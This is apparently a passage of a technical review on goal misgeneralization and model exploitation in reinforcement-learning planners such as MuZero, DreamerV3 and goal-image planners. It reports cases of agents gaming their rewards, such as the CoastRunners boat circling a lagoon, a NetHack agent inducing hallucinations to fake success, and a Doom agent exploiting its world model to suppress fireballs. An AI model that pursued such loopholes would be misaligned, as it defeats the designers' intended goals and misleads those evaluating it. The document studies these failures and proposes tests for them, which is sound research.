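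Shah and colleagues also describe a grid-world agent that collects apples and picks up shields against monsters, and a version of the coin-collecting agent. None of these descriptions includes a learned world model of the kind Dreamer and MuZero use. The spreadsheet may include other cases that people have submitted since.

### Why the lists cannot give a rate

Three of the 62 entries, about 5%, involve agents with world models. The lists don't include how many such agents researchers have trained and watched, including those that did nothing odd, so the 5% doesn't show how often these agents misbehave. It would suggest that they misbehave unusually often if they were 1% of all agents trained, but unusually rarely if they were 20%.

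The number of entries in a catalogue depends on how people divide up the incidents. In Krakovna's list, one 1994 paper on evolved creatures accounts for three entries, while four different exploits by hide-and-seek agents share a single entry.

The way entries are chosen also makes catalogues less likely to include model exploitation. *Specification gaming examples in AI* collects submissions of behavior that is clearly a hack rather than just a poor solution. A planner with a wrong forecast usually looks clumsy. For example, it might push a block to the wrong place and stop, which few people would think worth submitting.

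Loopholes may also go unreported when researchers only want to compare algorithms. As Krakovna and colleagues point out, it makes no difference to such a comparison whether an agent got its Atari score by exploiting a loophole. Much of the reputation of Dreamer and MuZero rests on such benchmarks, so either could have exploited a loophole without anyone reporting it. DreamerV3 is also newer than anything in the 62-entry copy, so its absence there means little.

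Researchers built some of the recorded cases of goal misgeneralization on purpose. *More examples of goal misgeneralization* reports that the partner-following agent and a case involving the language model InstructGPT arose without deliberate effort to produce the failure. For the grid world with monsters, the researchers had chosen the mechanism in advance. A constructed case proves that a failure is possible, but it is little evidence of how often the failure would occur on its own.

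The lists do support the inference that, for Dreamer and MuZero, how the agent learns doesn't matter much when the flaw is in the reward rule. Dharna and colleagues recount the example of *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game in which the reward was the game score. An agent circled a lagoon, hit three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. DreamerV3 or MuZero would have the same incentive if trained on the same score, though either might not discover the lagoon. The inference doesn't apply to a planner that works from a goal image, because it has no such score to collect.

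### The CoinRun experiment

An experiment can vary the suspected cause of a failure, which a list of incidents cannot do. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports the main experiment on goal misgeneralization and is the source of the coin example mentioned earlier. It uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall.

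The agent learned a policy and a critic directly from experience, without a world model. It trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard model-free method, for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

The agent did not ignore the coin completely. An agent that runs to the end of a level will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so the researchers estimated how often it would miss the coin if the coin were invisible. The trained agent missed somewhat less often than that. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment with the same amount of training, advises caution about such differences because an agent that is good at avoiding monsters and lava gets further and may collect extra coins without aiming for them.

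Varying the training levels largely fixed the problem. When just 2% of the levels had randomly placed coins, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level, after which their agent could find coins anywhere. But in a maze where the agent had to find cheese, more variety was needed. Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear in a growing region around the top right corner, and the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

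The policy and the critic had learned different wrong goals, with the policy favoring movement to the right and the critic favoring the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues checked the critic on 950 images and found that its value estimates were much higher at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was visible. When they made the end wall passable, the critic gave its highest value to standing just in front of it, but the agent went straight through in all 114 cases where it got that far.

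Dreamer and MuZero both have a policy and a value estimate, the parts in which this failure occurred. DreamerV3 chooses actions with its policy alone, so if that policy had learned to move right, nothing would correct it at the moment of action. MuZero's search would combine a policy prior, a value estimate and a predicted reward, each of which could have learned something different, so the outcome is hard to guess. A reward predictor that had learned to predict reward for touching the coin might outweigh a value estimate that was higher near the wall, at least when the coin was close enough for the search to reach it.

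Goal misgeneralization also requires competence, and Langosco and colleagues give a test for it. They compare two explanations of a path τ through the environment. On one, an agent is pursuing some reward R, and the probability of the path is

p(agent)(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

where the sum runs over possible rewards and η(R) is the prior probability of each. On the other, a simple device reacts mechanically to what is in front of it, with probability p(device)(τ). The agent counts as misgeneralizing if its real reward is low but p(agent) is on average higher than p(device).

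In a small grid world, the calculated probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for paths that led reliably to the goal's old position and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the researchers relied on observing the agent's behavior.

No published work appears to test DreamerV3 or MuZero on CoinRun with the coin moved, so the evidence about them is indirect. *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024) trained an agent partly on imagined experience and tested it on CoinRun and three other games. The agent trained for a million real steps on 200 levels, then for another million steps inside a fixed world model, before being tested on the full range of levels. But this measures whether skills transfer to new levels of the same kind, where an agent that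 pursued the coin would do as well as one that headed for the right-hand wall.

### How many unusual levels does training need?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few unusual levels can make such a difference. A level is "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal there perfectly and still lose true reward. If a share α of training levels are distinguishing and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most α on average, because it loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing one. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, and if the allowed shortfall is α or more, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

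The damage appears after deployment. If a share β of the new levels are distinguishing, and pursuing the wrong goal loses more than C on each, the average loss exceeds β · C. The theorem shows only that training could produce such a policy; whether it does depends on which goal is easier to learn.

Their remedy is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, meaning the gap between the best possible return on a level and the agent's own. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from its usual corner, so training keeps presenting those levels. A policy that can see which level it is in could in principle be optimal on all of them, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. In the ideal case, a policy within ε of that minimum is therefore guaranteed to fall at most ε short of the best possible return on any mixture of levels.

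Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with PPO agents on three maze games. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents learned the wrong goal in two of the games until about 10% of the levels distinguished it from the intended goal, while 1% was enough in the third. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

Training on high-regret levels usually did better. In the game with cheese in a corner, every version of this method worked when distinguishing levels had a 1% share. The strongest version, which edited levels to make new ones and calculated the best possible return exactly, worked at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%. Exact calculation is rarely possible outside small mazes. When the same method had to estimate the best return from the agent's past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex game, where the agent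 collects keys to open chests. The agent so rarely got a good return by chance on the distinguishing levels that the method underestimated the best return possible there.

These agents were model-free too. The study mentions world models only as a possible source of training situations, citing Dreamer and MuZero among its examples. That might work, but a world model trained only on mazes with cheese in the corner could easily mispredict mazes where the cheese is elsewhere.

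A planner trained on fixed logs receives no reward during training, so there is no regret to maximize, but its designers can still choose the logs. If the robot's arm always ends up beside the cube, they could record some episodes where it doesn't, which would serve the same purpose as moving the coins in *CoinRun*. *CoinRun* gives this some support, since one of its agents kept learning on levels with moved coins, without any reward information from them, and learned the right goal.

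### Better predictions in pursuit of the wrong goal

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* argues that a more accurate world model can make a planner less safe when the agent's learned reward has a consistent bias, because the agent then pursues the wrong goal more competently.

The paper's example is PlaNet, Dreamer's predecessor, which searches for plans much as LeWorldModel does but scores them with a learned reward. The paper includes no experiment on this point and says it's unclear what PlaNet's reward model really represents.

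Greater competence does not always worsen performance on the intended goal. If the moved coin lies on the direct route to the end of the level, an agent that runs right more skillfully will collect it more often. Performance worsens only when the learned goal draws the agent away from the intended one, or when a less competent agent would have reached the intended outcome by luck.

The argument does not fully carry over to a joint-embedding planner, where the encoder takes the place of the biased reward model. A learned reward can rate a wrong outcome above the right one even when both are available. The joint-embedding planner instead scores outcomes by distance, which cannot be less than zero and is zero for a state that produces exactly the goal image, so no outcome can score better than a perfect match, however badly the encoder weighs the features of a scene.

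Bad weighting matters when a perfect match is out of reach. Suppose the encoder exaggerates the arm's position, so that the cost is

C = 10 · a² + b²

where a is the arm's distance in centimeters from its position in the goal image, and b is the cube's. These are invented numbers:

| Plan | Arm off by | Cube off by | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park the arm, leave the cube | 0 cm | 10 cm | 100 |
| Move the cube, leave the arm nearby | 4 cm | 0 cm | 160 |
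| Do both | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 |

If there is time to both move the cube and park the arm, better forecasts help because they lead the planner to the third plan. If the plan is too short for both, a planner with perfect forecasts always parks the arm and leaves the cube, while one with poor forecasts might overrate the second plan and move the cube by mistake. The argument therefore carries over to short plans, where a better world model makes the failure more reliable.

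An encoder that leaves out the cube is worse, because the cost becomes 10 · a² and parking the arm scores zero whatever happens to the cube. Better forecasts can't separate the first plan from the third, since both have the same cost.

So the argument applies to these planners under narrower conditions than to an agent with a learned reward. They have no trained policy that could carry a wrong goal from one task to the next, and if a planner pursues the wrong goal, the user can supply a different image. But the encoder stays the same, so a new image helps only if the encoder represents how it differs from the old one.

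### What a goal image leaves open

A perfect match may still be the wrong outcome, because one image can fit several states of the world. For example, the simulated hand only seemed to grasp an object. According to Dharna and colleagues, the experimenters added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A second camera might also help a planner judge depth.

In the dungeon game *NetHack*, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The test for success was whether the Oracle's symbol appeared next to the agent. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a monster that causes hallucinations, which make other monsters change their appearance at random. Eventually one of them looked like the Oracle. The agent's apparent success rate was 40%. A goal image would have the same weakness because it also specifies how things should look.

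Images also specify too much. A photograph of a cup on a shelf includes the lighting, the robot's posture and everything else in the frame, and a distance between embeddings doesn't separate the details the user cares about from the rest. Irrelevant detail also caused a fixed reward formula to fail for an agent playing *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, its designer rewarded it whenever the screen differed enough from every stored screen. The agent stayed near the starting town, where animated water and flowers kept producing new screens. Raising the threshold for how much a screen had to differ fixed the problem.

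That agent looked for difference, while a goal-image planner looks for similarity, but both formulas count everything the representation includes. An encoder that discarded the ripples on the water would have removed this loophole. Dharna and colleagues warn that a more abstract representation may only move the problem, because something irrelevant can vary at that level too. How strongly existing planners react to changes in appearance has to be tested directly.

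### Goals that no plan can reach

The trade-off between the arm and the cube arises whenever the robot cannot achieve what the goal image shows, for example because the cube is beyond the arm's reach or the photograph shows a different cube. The formula still gives every plan a cost, and the search returns the plan with the lowest one, which is the nearest match to the goal image under the encoder's weighting. Unless someone adds a check, the planner cannot report that the goal is impossible.

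*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025) studies a related problem in agents that generate their own targets, such as intermediate states to aim for. Most such agents accept any target they generate, even an unachievable one, and then behave erratically in pursuit of it. Zhao distinguishes permanently infeasible targets from temporarily infeasible ones, and adds a separate network, a feasibility evaluator, that estimates whether the agent can reach a target and rejects it if not. The evaluator improved several kinds of planning agent, and the thesis includes a version for DreamerV2, DreamerV3's predecessor.

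*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024), which presents the same approach, warns that unsuitable training can make the evaluator accept impossible targets, and that more training of the same kind won't fix this. When the evaluator works, a bad target wastes only the computation needed to generate and reject it.

With LeWorldModel or V-JEPA 2-AC, a person supplies the target, so the agent cannot hallucinate it, but the person can still choose an impossible one. A crude check would be whether even the best plan has a high predicted cost. A trained evaluator could help distinguish impossible targets from those that take more steps than the plan allows, which this check would not do.

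A feasibility evaluator would not help with ambiguous goal images. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* shows that a target covering several states is infeasible only if all of those states are infeasible. If an image could show either a grasp or a hand hovering in front of the object, the evaluator would therefore approve it as long as hovering is possible. The planner could then satisfy the goal by hovering instead of grasping.

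### A CoinRun-style test for a goal-image planner

An experiment like CoinRun, with just a simulated arm and cube, could show whether a planner's encoder has learned to ignore the object that matters. In the training logs, the arm would always end up beside the cube, as the coin always lay beside the wall in CoinRun. In further sets of logs, the arm and cube would end up apart in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of episodes. The test goals would show the cube at its target and the arm parked far away.

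The researchers would run three versions of the planner on the same goals:

| Source of the forecasts | How the planner scores a plan | What could explain a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Learned world model | Distance between embeddings | Any part of the planner |
| Simulator | Distance between embeddings | The encoder, the goal image or a weak search |
| Simulator | True positions of arm and cube | A weak search or a goal out of reach |

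In the second version, the simulator carries out every candidate plan and the encoder processes the resulting image, so the forecasts contain no error. This version directly tests the argument about better predictions. If the planner leaves the cube behind more often with perfect forecasts than with learned ones, greater accuracy has made it better at the wrong task. Varying the length of the plans would show whether this happens only when they are too short to match both positions.

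As a counterpart to the invisible coin, the test also needs a planner that scores only the arm's true position, to show how often the cube reaches its target by accident. The clearest sign of a wrong goal would be an arm positioned exactly as in the image, with the cube far from its target and a low realized cost. If the arm is also in the wrong place, the planner is probably just incompetent.

A variation could borrow from another maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent to find a yellow line and then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned to rely on color more than shape. For a planner, the scene could contain a red cube and a blue ball, and the goal image could show a blue cube at the target. No plan can match that image exactly, so the object the planner moves would indicate whether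 its encoder gives more weight to color or to shape. The researchers would have to repeat the trial with the objects' starting positions swapped, in case the planner moves whichever is closer.

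## Controlled tests of MuZero's learned model

The public lists contain no failure of MuZero, but several research groups have tested the agent by replacing one of its parts and measuring how well it still plays. Search in MuZero's learned model failed completely on two of three tasks without the policy prior, the network output that suggests good actions to the search. This result is the most relevant to joint-embedding planners because they usually have no policy prior.

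### How the policy prior steers the search

In each state s along a simulated path, Schrittwieser and colleagues have the search pick the action a with the highest

Q(s, a) + P(s, a) · [√N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))] · (c₁ + log[(N(s) + c₂ + 1) / c₂])

Q(s, a) is the average score of the simulated paths that have taken action a from state s. MuZero rescales these averages so that the lowest in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. P(s, a) is the policy prior, the probability the policy network gives the action. N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have taken the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions from that state. The constants c₁ = 1.25 and c₂ = 19,652 keep the last factor between 1.25 and 1.3 in searches of the usual size.

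Everything after Q is a bonus for actions that the search has tried less often than the prior recommends. The bonus grows while the search tries other actions and shrinks when it tries this one. Because P multiplies the bonus, an action with a very low prior may have to wait a long time for its first trial. Suppose there are only two actions, A has a steady average of 0.5, and B is untried, which counts as 0:

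| Prior of B | Simulations before the search first tries B |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 31 |
| 0.01 | about 1,600 |

If B had a prior of 0.01, MuZero's search would finish its usual 50 or 800 simulations without trying it. During training, MuZero adds random noise to the prior at the first step, so the search might sometimes try B. The real action depends on the visit counts, so the prior also influences the final choice.

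The prior also keeps the search away from illegal moves. MuZero checks the rules only for the first move of a search. Further down the tree, a simulation could place a stone on an occupied point, and the only safeguard is that the policy network soon learns not to suggest moves that never occur in its training games. The dynamics function is not trained on such moves, so its predictions about them are unreliable. The prior can therefore lower g in the regret bound of 2g by removing badly predicted plans from consideration.

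This protection weakens as the search grows, because the bonus matters less relative to Q. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2022) points out that the values in the tree converge to those of the best policy in the learned model. Where that model is inaccurate, the resulting action can be arbitrarily bad in the real environment.

### Accuracy away from the agent's own play

Jinke He and colleagues measured how quickly MuZero's predictions worsen when the agent considers unfamiliar behavior. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, each with a different random seed. All three environments were deterministic, so an action in a given state always had the same result.

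Their measure compares the reward that a sequence of h actions really earns with the reward the model predicts for it:

error = | Σ γᵏ · r(k) − Σ γᵏ · u(k) |, with k running from 0 to h − 1

Here r(k) is the real reward at step k, u(k) is the predicted reward and γ is the discount. The error for a policy is the absolute value of the average difference over the action sequences the policy would produce. This calculation doesn't use the value network, so any error comes from the encoder, the dynamics or the predicted rewards.

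On the agent's own policy, the model's errors were close to zero for short forecasts and grew with forecast length. The longest forecasts here covered 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths the model ran forward in training. MuZero's model therefore made errors even when it forecast familiar behavior over lengths used in training.

He and colleagues then evaluated all 256 possible sequences of eight actions in Cart Pole, which has two actions, and every sequence of four actions in the other two tasks. The error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This held in all three tasks and seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agent's behavior, and therefore its data, became less varied.

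Many of those sequences are ones no sensible agent would choose, so errors about them might not matter. But a planner needs accurate predictions about behavior better than any it has seen. To test whether MuZero's models provide them, He and colleagues took models saved at different points in training and used each to evaluate the same agent's policies from other points. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors about the later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. Forecasts of 50 steps showed the same general pattern, with much larger errors.

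### Search with and without the prior

To find out how these errors affect planning, He and colleagues ran the tree search with either the learned model or the true simulator, and with either the policy prior or an equal probability for every action. They also replaced the value network's estimate at the end of each path with the sum of rewards from continuing with random actions. This ruled out the value network as a cause of failures, but it also made the planner weaker than the full MuZero agent.

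| Task | Learned model without the prior | Learned model with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Worked to some degree, but far below the simulator | Beat the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Lunar Lander | Failed completely | Beat the policy network alone, given enough simulations |
| Breakout | Failed completely | Improved with more simulations, but never beat the policy network alone |

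Even with the prior, search in the learned model improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander much less than search in the simulator did.

Comparisons with the simulator help show whether the prior only saves time or also keeps the search away from bad predictions. With a perfect model, a prior mainly saves time, since a large enough search would find the good actions anyway. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, removing the prior did more damage with the learned model than with the simulator, and extra simulations did not quickly make up for it. The prior therefore seems to have done both. In Cart Pole agents early in training, the paths that the search simulated also had smaller value errors when the prior guided it, which supports this interpretation. Breakout did not show the larger gap with the learned model, so its failure is weaker evidence of a problem with the model.

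The length of the forecasts may also explain part of the result. The planning horizon was 16 steps in Cart Pole, 128 in Lunar Lander and 32 in Breakout, or about 1.6, 13 and 6 times as far as the model predicted in training. Search without the prior worked at all only in Cart Pole, where this ratio was smallest. Three tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but a model trained on 10-step forecasts could easily fail at 128 steps for reasons that wouldn't affect a planner that looks only a few steps ahead. The models were also tiny, with embeddings of 8 numbers in Cart Pole and 10 in Lunar Lander.

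### When the value network is at fault

Search without a prior can also fail when the model is perfect. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues switched trained MuZero agents to breadth-first search, which tries every action in turn regardless of the prior. Performance collapsed, even when the search used the true simulator and only the value network could be wrong. In the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, for example, using five simulations to try each of the five actions once and then choosing the one with the highest value was substantially worse than following the policy network without search. They suggest that the value network makes its largest errors on actions the policy rarely takes, and they expect the same problem for any planner that uses a value function without a prior when rewards are sparse.

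AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, searches with the exact rules of the game. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained their own version of AlphaZero to play Go, then trained a second agent to beat it. The second agent learned to keep playing until the board was nearly full. In one game, AlphaZero then passed, its opponent passed too, and AlphaZero lost. Its value network had given passing a value of 1.0, a certain win.

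The policy network gave passing a very low prior, so the search barely considered it until the end of the game. With enough simulations the estimated value of passing fell, in one case to 0.23, but by then passing had so many visits that AlphaZero chose it anyway. AlphaZero had the rules of the game, so a wrong world model can't explain the mistake. The prior, which protects MuZero from bad predictions, made the mistake worse here by delaying the search that could have corrected the value.

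The loss also depended on how the computer scored the game. Human players would have removed the opponent's dead stones, which could not escape capture, and AlphaZero would have won. The error doesn't count as gaming by AlphaZero, because AlphaZero's search moved the estimate in the right direction and the opponent's training targeted the weakness.

LeWorldModel has no value network, so it can't repeat this exact failure. But if the goal lies beyond the end of a plan, the distance to the goal's embedding serves as a rough estimate of how promising the final state is. That estimate can be wrong even when the forecast is perfect. For example, a robot just across a wall from its goal may look close even though the way around is long.

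### Why MuZero plays well anyway

MuZero reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi despite its imperfect model. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) investigated why, using one agent for each of five games: Go on a small board, Gomoku (five in a row), Breakout, *Ms. Pacman* and Pong. The researchers added a decoder that turns hidden states back into images. In the board games, the decoded forecasts stayed accurate for a few steps and were blurry by step 20. In the Atari games, errors in small moving objects appeared sooner, and the decoder for Breakout couldn't show the ball even in the present state.

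Guei and colleagues also found impossible positions in Gomoku search trees. Some came from placing a stone on an occupied point, and others from playing on after one side had won. Larger searches contained more positions past the end of the game. These positions did little harm at first because the value estimates stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end.

Averaging also helps. Q is the mean of many estimates, so if each estimate is the true value μ plus an error δ, then

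Q = μ + (average of the δ's)

In Go, averaging the estimates from 15 or 30 successive steps gave a much smaller error than a single estimate, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In Pong, averaging made no difference because the errors were consistently biased in one direction, although they stayed within a limited range.

This is good evidence that MuZero can tolerate random noise, but not that it can resist model exploitation. Guei and colleagues averaged over positions from games the agents actually played. A search that exploits errors would favor branches with overly high estimates, and those errors would not cancel. Their reference values also came from the value network's estimates of real positions, so a mistake that affected both estimates equally would not show up. LeWorldModel scores each plan by a single predicted embedding, so it doesn't average in this way.

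MuZero's success also depends less on looking far ahead than its design suggests. Hamrick and colleagues scored agents across eight tasks on a scale where a randomly initialized policy gets 0% and the full agent gets 100%. Agents that searched during training but played directly from the policy network scored a median of 90.3%. Looking only two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable play even in Go and Sokoban. Much of MuZero's skill is therefore in its policy network, which can still play well when the search adds little. LeWorldModel has no policy network, so bad forecasts affect every action it takes.

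Planning also helped little in unfamiliar environments. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a simplified version of *Ms. Pacman* and tested them on new ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly. Searching with the true simulator helped more, but scores still leveled off far below what an agent could achieve by training on the new mazes. Even an accurate model was not enough when the policy and value networks did not generalize.

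### Failure to plan or gaming?

If search exploits a model's errors, more search should eventually make an agent play worse. MuZero shows this in some games but not in others:

- In Go, Schrittwieser and colleagues let MuZero search for up to 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it kept pace with a search that used the exact rules.
- Across the Atari games, its scores leveled off at around 100 simulations and then fell slightly.
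- The agents that Guei and colleagues trained on Breakout and *Ms. Pacman* got worse after thousands of simulations, while Pong stayed the same and both board games improved.
- In the new mazes, scores began to fall beyond 125 simulations with the learned model, but only at 3,125 with the simulator.

The maze result comes closest to showing model exploitation, because scores started to decline much earlier with the learned model. But scores fell with the simulator too, so errors in the value and policy networks must account for part of the decline. Longer searches also rely on longer forecasts, which could become useless without being systematically too optimistic.

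These studies leave open whether MuZero's search exploits its model's errors. Testing this would require comparing the return that the search predicted for its chosen action with the real return, and none of the studies reports that comparison. He et al. measured absolute errors, which don't distinguish overestimates from underestimates. Their Lunar Lander agents may have pursued rewards that did not exist, which would be model exploitation. Alternatively, the model may have predicted similar returns for every action, leaving the search no basis for choosing between them, which would be an ordinary planning failure. The MuZero experiments do show that planning with the learned model often works badly outside familiar behavior, but none of them found a loophole in the reward.

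### Joint-embedding planners as MuZero without a prior

Like MuZero without its prior, a joint-embedding planner that uses CEM does not penalize a plan for being unlike anything in the training logs. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) describes CEM as ranking plans only by their predicted distance to the goal.

The distribution from which CEM draws its first plans weakly guides the search. *Skill-JEPA* (2026), which plans with learned codes for short runs of actions, bounds the model's average error on these first plans by its error on the training codes plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the mismatch between the planner's starting distribution and the data, and is zero if the two are the same. But the bound covers only one prediction step, and it no longer applies directly once CEM starts refitting its distribution.

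*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* gives a Push-T example in which CEM's refitting clearly moved the search away from the demonstrations. CEM found a plan with a predicted cost of 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's actions, while the largest action in its plan grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. An unusual plan can still succeed, and the example doesn't include the real outcome.

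The closest counterpart to the experiment by He and colleagues suggests that a missing prior is costly but not fatal. Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, kept a trained LeWorldModel fixed and added a small network that predicts actions from the present and goal embeddings. Its output set the center and spread of the plans the search sampled. Their planner used a relative of CEM called MPPI, which averages the best plans with more weight on the cheaper ones, and it planned again after every action. The middle column below follows from the gains they report:

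| Task | Action network alone | Search without the prior, 128 plans per round | Search with the prior, 32 plans per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 28.2% | 58.8% | 80.6% |
| Cube | 68.0% | 48.2% | 82.8% |
| Two-room navigation | 75.6% | 73.4% | 81.8% |
| Reacher | 7.0% | 43.8% | 60.0% |

Search with LeWorldModel succeeded in 44% to 73% of trials without a prior, whereas search with MuZero's model failed completely without one on Lunar Lander. Several differences could explain this. LeWorldModel's search extends only five model steps, compared with up to 128 in the Lunar Lander test, and its embeddings have 192 numbers instead of 10. LeWorldModel is also trained to match the real next embedding, while MuZero's hidden states only have to support predictions of reward, value and policy. He et al. suggest that richer training signals might generalize better when data is scarce. However,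 Hamrick et al. found that training MuZero to reconstruct its observations made the model only slightly more accurate and didn't change the overall results.

Using four times as many plans did not make up for the missing prior on any of the four tasks. That resembles the MuZero result, but *PRISM* does not include a matching comparison with a perfect simulator. The prior may have helped the search avoid bad forecasts, or may only have started the search closer to a good plan.

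LeWorldModel may not keep the advantage of short plans. Maes and colleagues name short horizons as a limitation, and longer plans would bring it closer to the conditions under which MuZero's model failed. In *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026), LeWorldModel with CEM averaged 50.9% over ten tasks, most with goals 25 steps away, and 10.9% on a set of four tasks with goals 100 steps away. LeWAM, which trains a policy and a world model together, scored 93.5% and 46.2% respectively. It draws plans from the policy, refines them, and adds a small penalty for moving far from the originals, much as MuZero's prior discourages unusual actions. But its encoder and search method also differ from LeWorldModel's, so the improvement can't be attributed to the prior alone.

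Adding a policy prior also reintroduces a component that can learn the wrong behavior. If the training logs contain only one way of doing a task, the prior may keep the search from finding a better one. *VPFlow* (2026) searches only among the outputs of a learned policy, which keeps its plans close to the data but leaves this restriction in place. *Exploring Temporal Context-Aware Physical Grounding in Latent World Models* (2026) instead takes only some of the candidates in each CEM round from the prior and the rest from the ordinary search. This allows plans that the prior would not propose, but also plans whose outcomes the model predicts badly.

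## Policies trained inside a learned model: VizDoom, DreamerV3 and a ten-hero game

None of the MuZero experiments compared the return predicted by the search with the return the agent received. Researchers have made that comparison for agents whose policy is trained inside a learned model. Over many updates, such a policy can come to depend on the model's errors.

LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2-AC search the model afresh for each plan and have no policy to train in this way. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that prediction errors in a planner affect the next action, whereas training in imagination spreads them through the updates to the policy and the value function. The failures of trained policies therefore apply to these planners only if a single search can find the same errors.

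### The monsters that never fired

The *Doom* agent from the public lists of failures is the earliest of these cases. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a scenario from VizDoom, a version of the game for AI research. In the scenario, monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100.

Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. They trained an encoder on these games to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second network with a memory to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent would die. The policy had only 1,088 weights. An evolutionary search adjusted those weights to make the agent survive as long as possible, entirely inside the model.

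In early experiments, the policy learned to move in a way that kept the imagined monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball began to form, the policy sometimes moved in a way that made it vanish. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy had access to the world model's memory as well as the predicted embedding. Ha and Schmidhuber compare this to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

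Their remedy was to make the model more random. It predicts several possible next embeddings and a probability for each, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it samples the less likely ones. They trained a policy at each of five temperatures and then tested it over 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
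| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that acts at random scores 210 in the real game, so training at the two lowest temperatures was worse than useless.

Of those two rows, at least the one for the lowest temperature has a simpler explanation than exploitation. In any one time step, a monster usually isn't firing. At a temperature of 0.1, the model almost always samples the likeliest outcome, so no fireball ever appears, whatever the agent does. Any policy would get close to a perfect score, so the search had nothing to learn from. The behavior that Ha and Schmidhuber watched is better evidence of exploitation, because particular movements suppressed fireballs that the model could otherwise produce.

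Scores inside the model fell steadily as the temperature rose, while scores in the real game peaked at a temperature of 1.15. The researchers therefore had to use the real game to choose the temperature.

Like LeWorldModel and unlike DreamerV3, the VizDoom agent's world model learned from a fixed set of recordings. It was never trained on what happened when the agent tried its tricks in the real game. LeWorldModel has no temperature to raise, because it predicts a single next embedding, and Ha and Schmidhuber considered models of that kind especially easy to exploit.

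### DreamerV3 in a maze

DreamerV3 should be harder to mislead, because it keeps collecting real experience and retraining its model. Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, nevertheless reports a very large gap between imagined and real reward. The task was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a target. Khassanov trained DreamerV3 with five random seeds and compared the average predicted reward in imagined rollouts with the average reward in the agent's stored real experience. The last column divides one by the other:

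| Steps in the environment | Imagined reward | Real reward in storage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 | 50 |
| 200,000 | 0.40 | 0.008 | 50 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 | 67 |
| 400,000 | 1.20 | 0.018 | 67 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 | 50 |

The agent's return in test runs stayed below 0.05 throughout.

The imagined and real rewards may be in different units. The environment's documentation, Farama's *Ant Maze*, gives the sparse reward as 1 at the target and 0 everywhere else, so a real average per step can't exceed 1. The imagined figure of 1.50 could be an impossible per-step prediction, since nothing limits the output of DreamerV3's reward network to that range, or it could be a total over a whole rollout. If it is the total for 16 steps and the stored figure is an average per step, the imagined reward is about 0.09 per step and the ratio falls from 50 to about 3. Such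 a mismatch would multiply every ratio by the same factor, which fits a ratio that was already 50 at the first measurement and stayed close to it.

The stored reward of 0.030 per step is also hard to reconcile with the test return of under 0.05, because an episode of only 100 steps would earn 3 points on average. The figure makes more sense as a success rate of 3% per episode, but then it isn't clear what to compare the imagined figure with. The raw rewards for each step would settle this.

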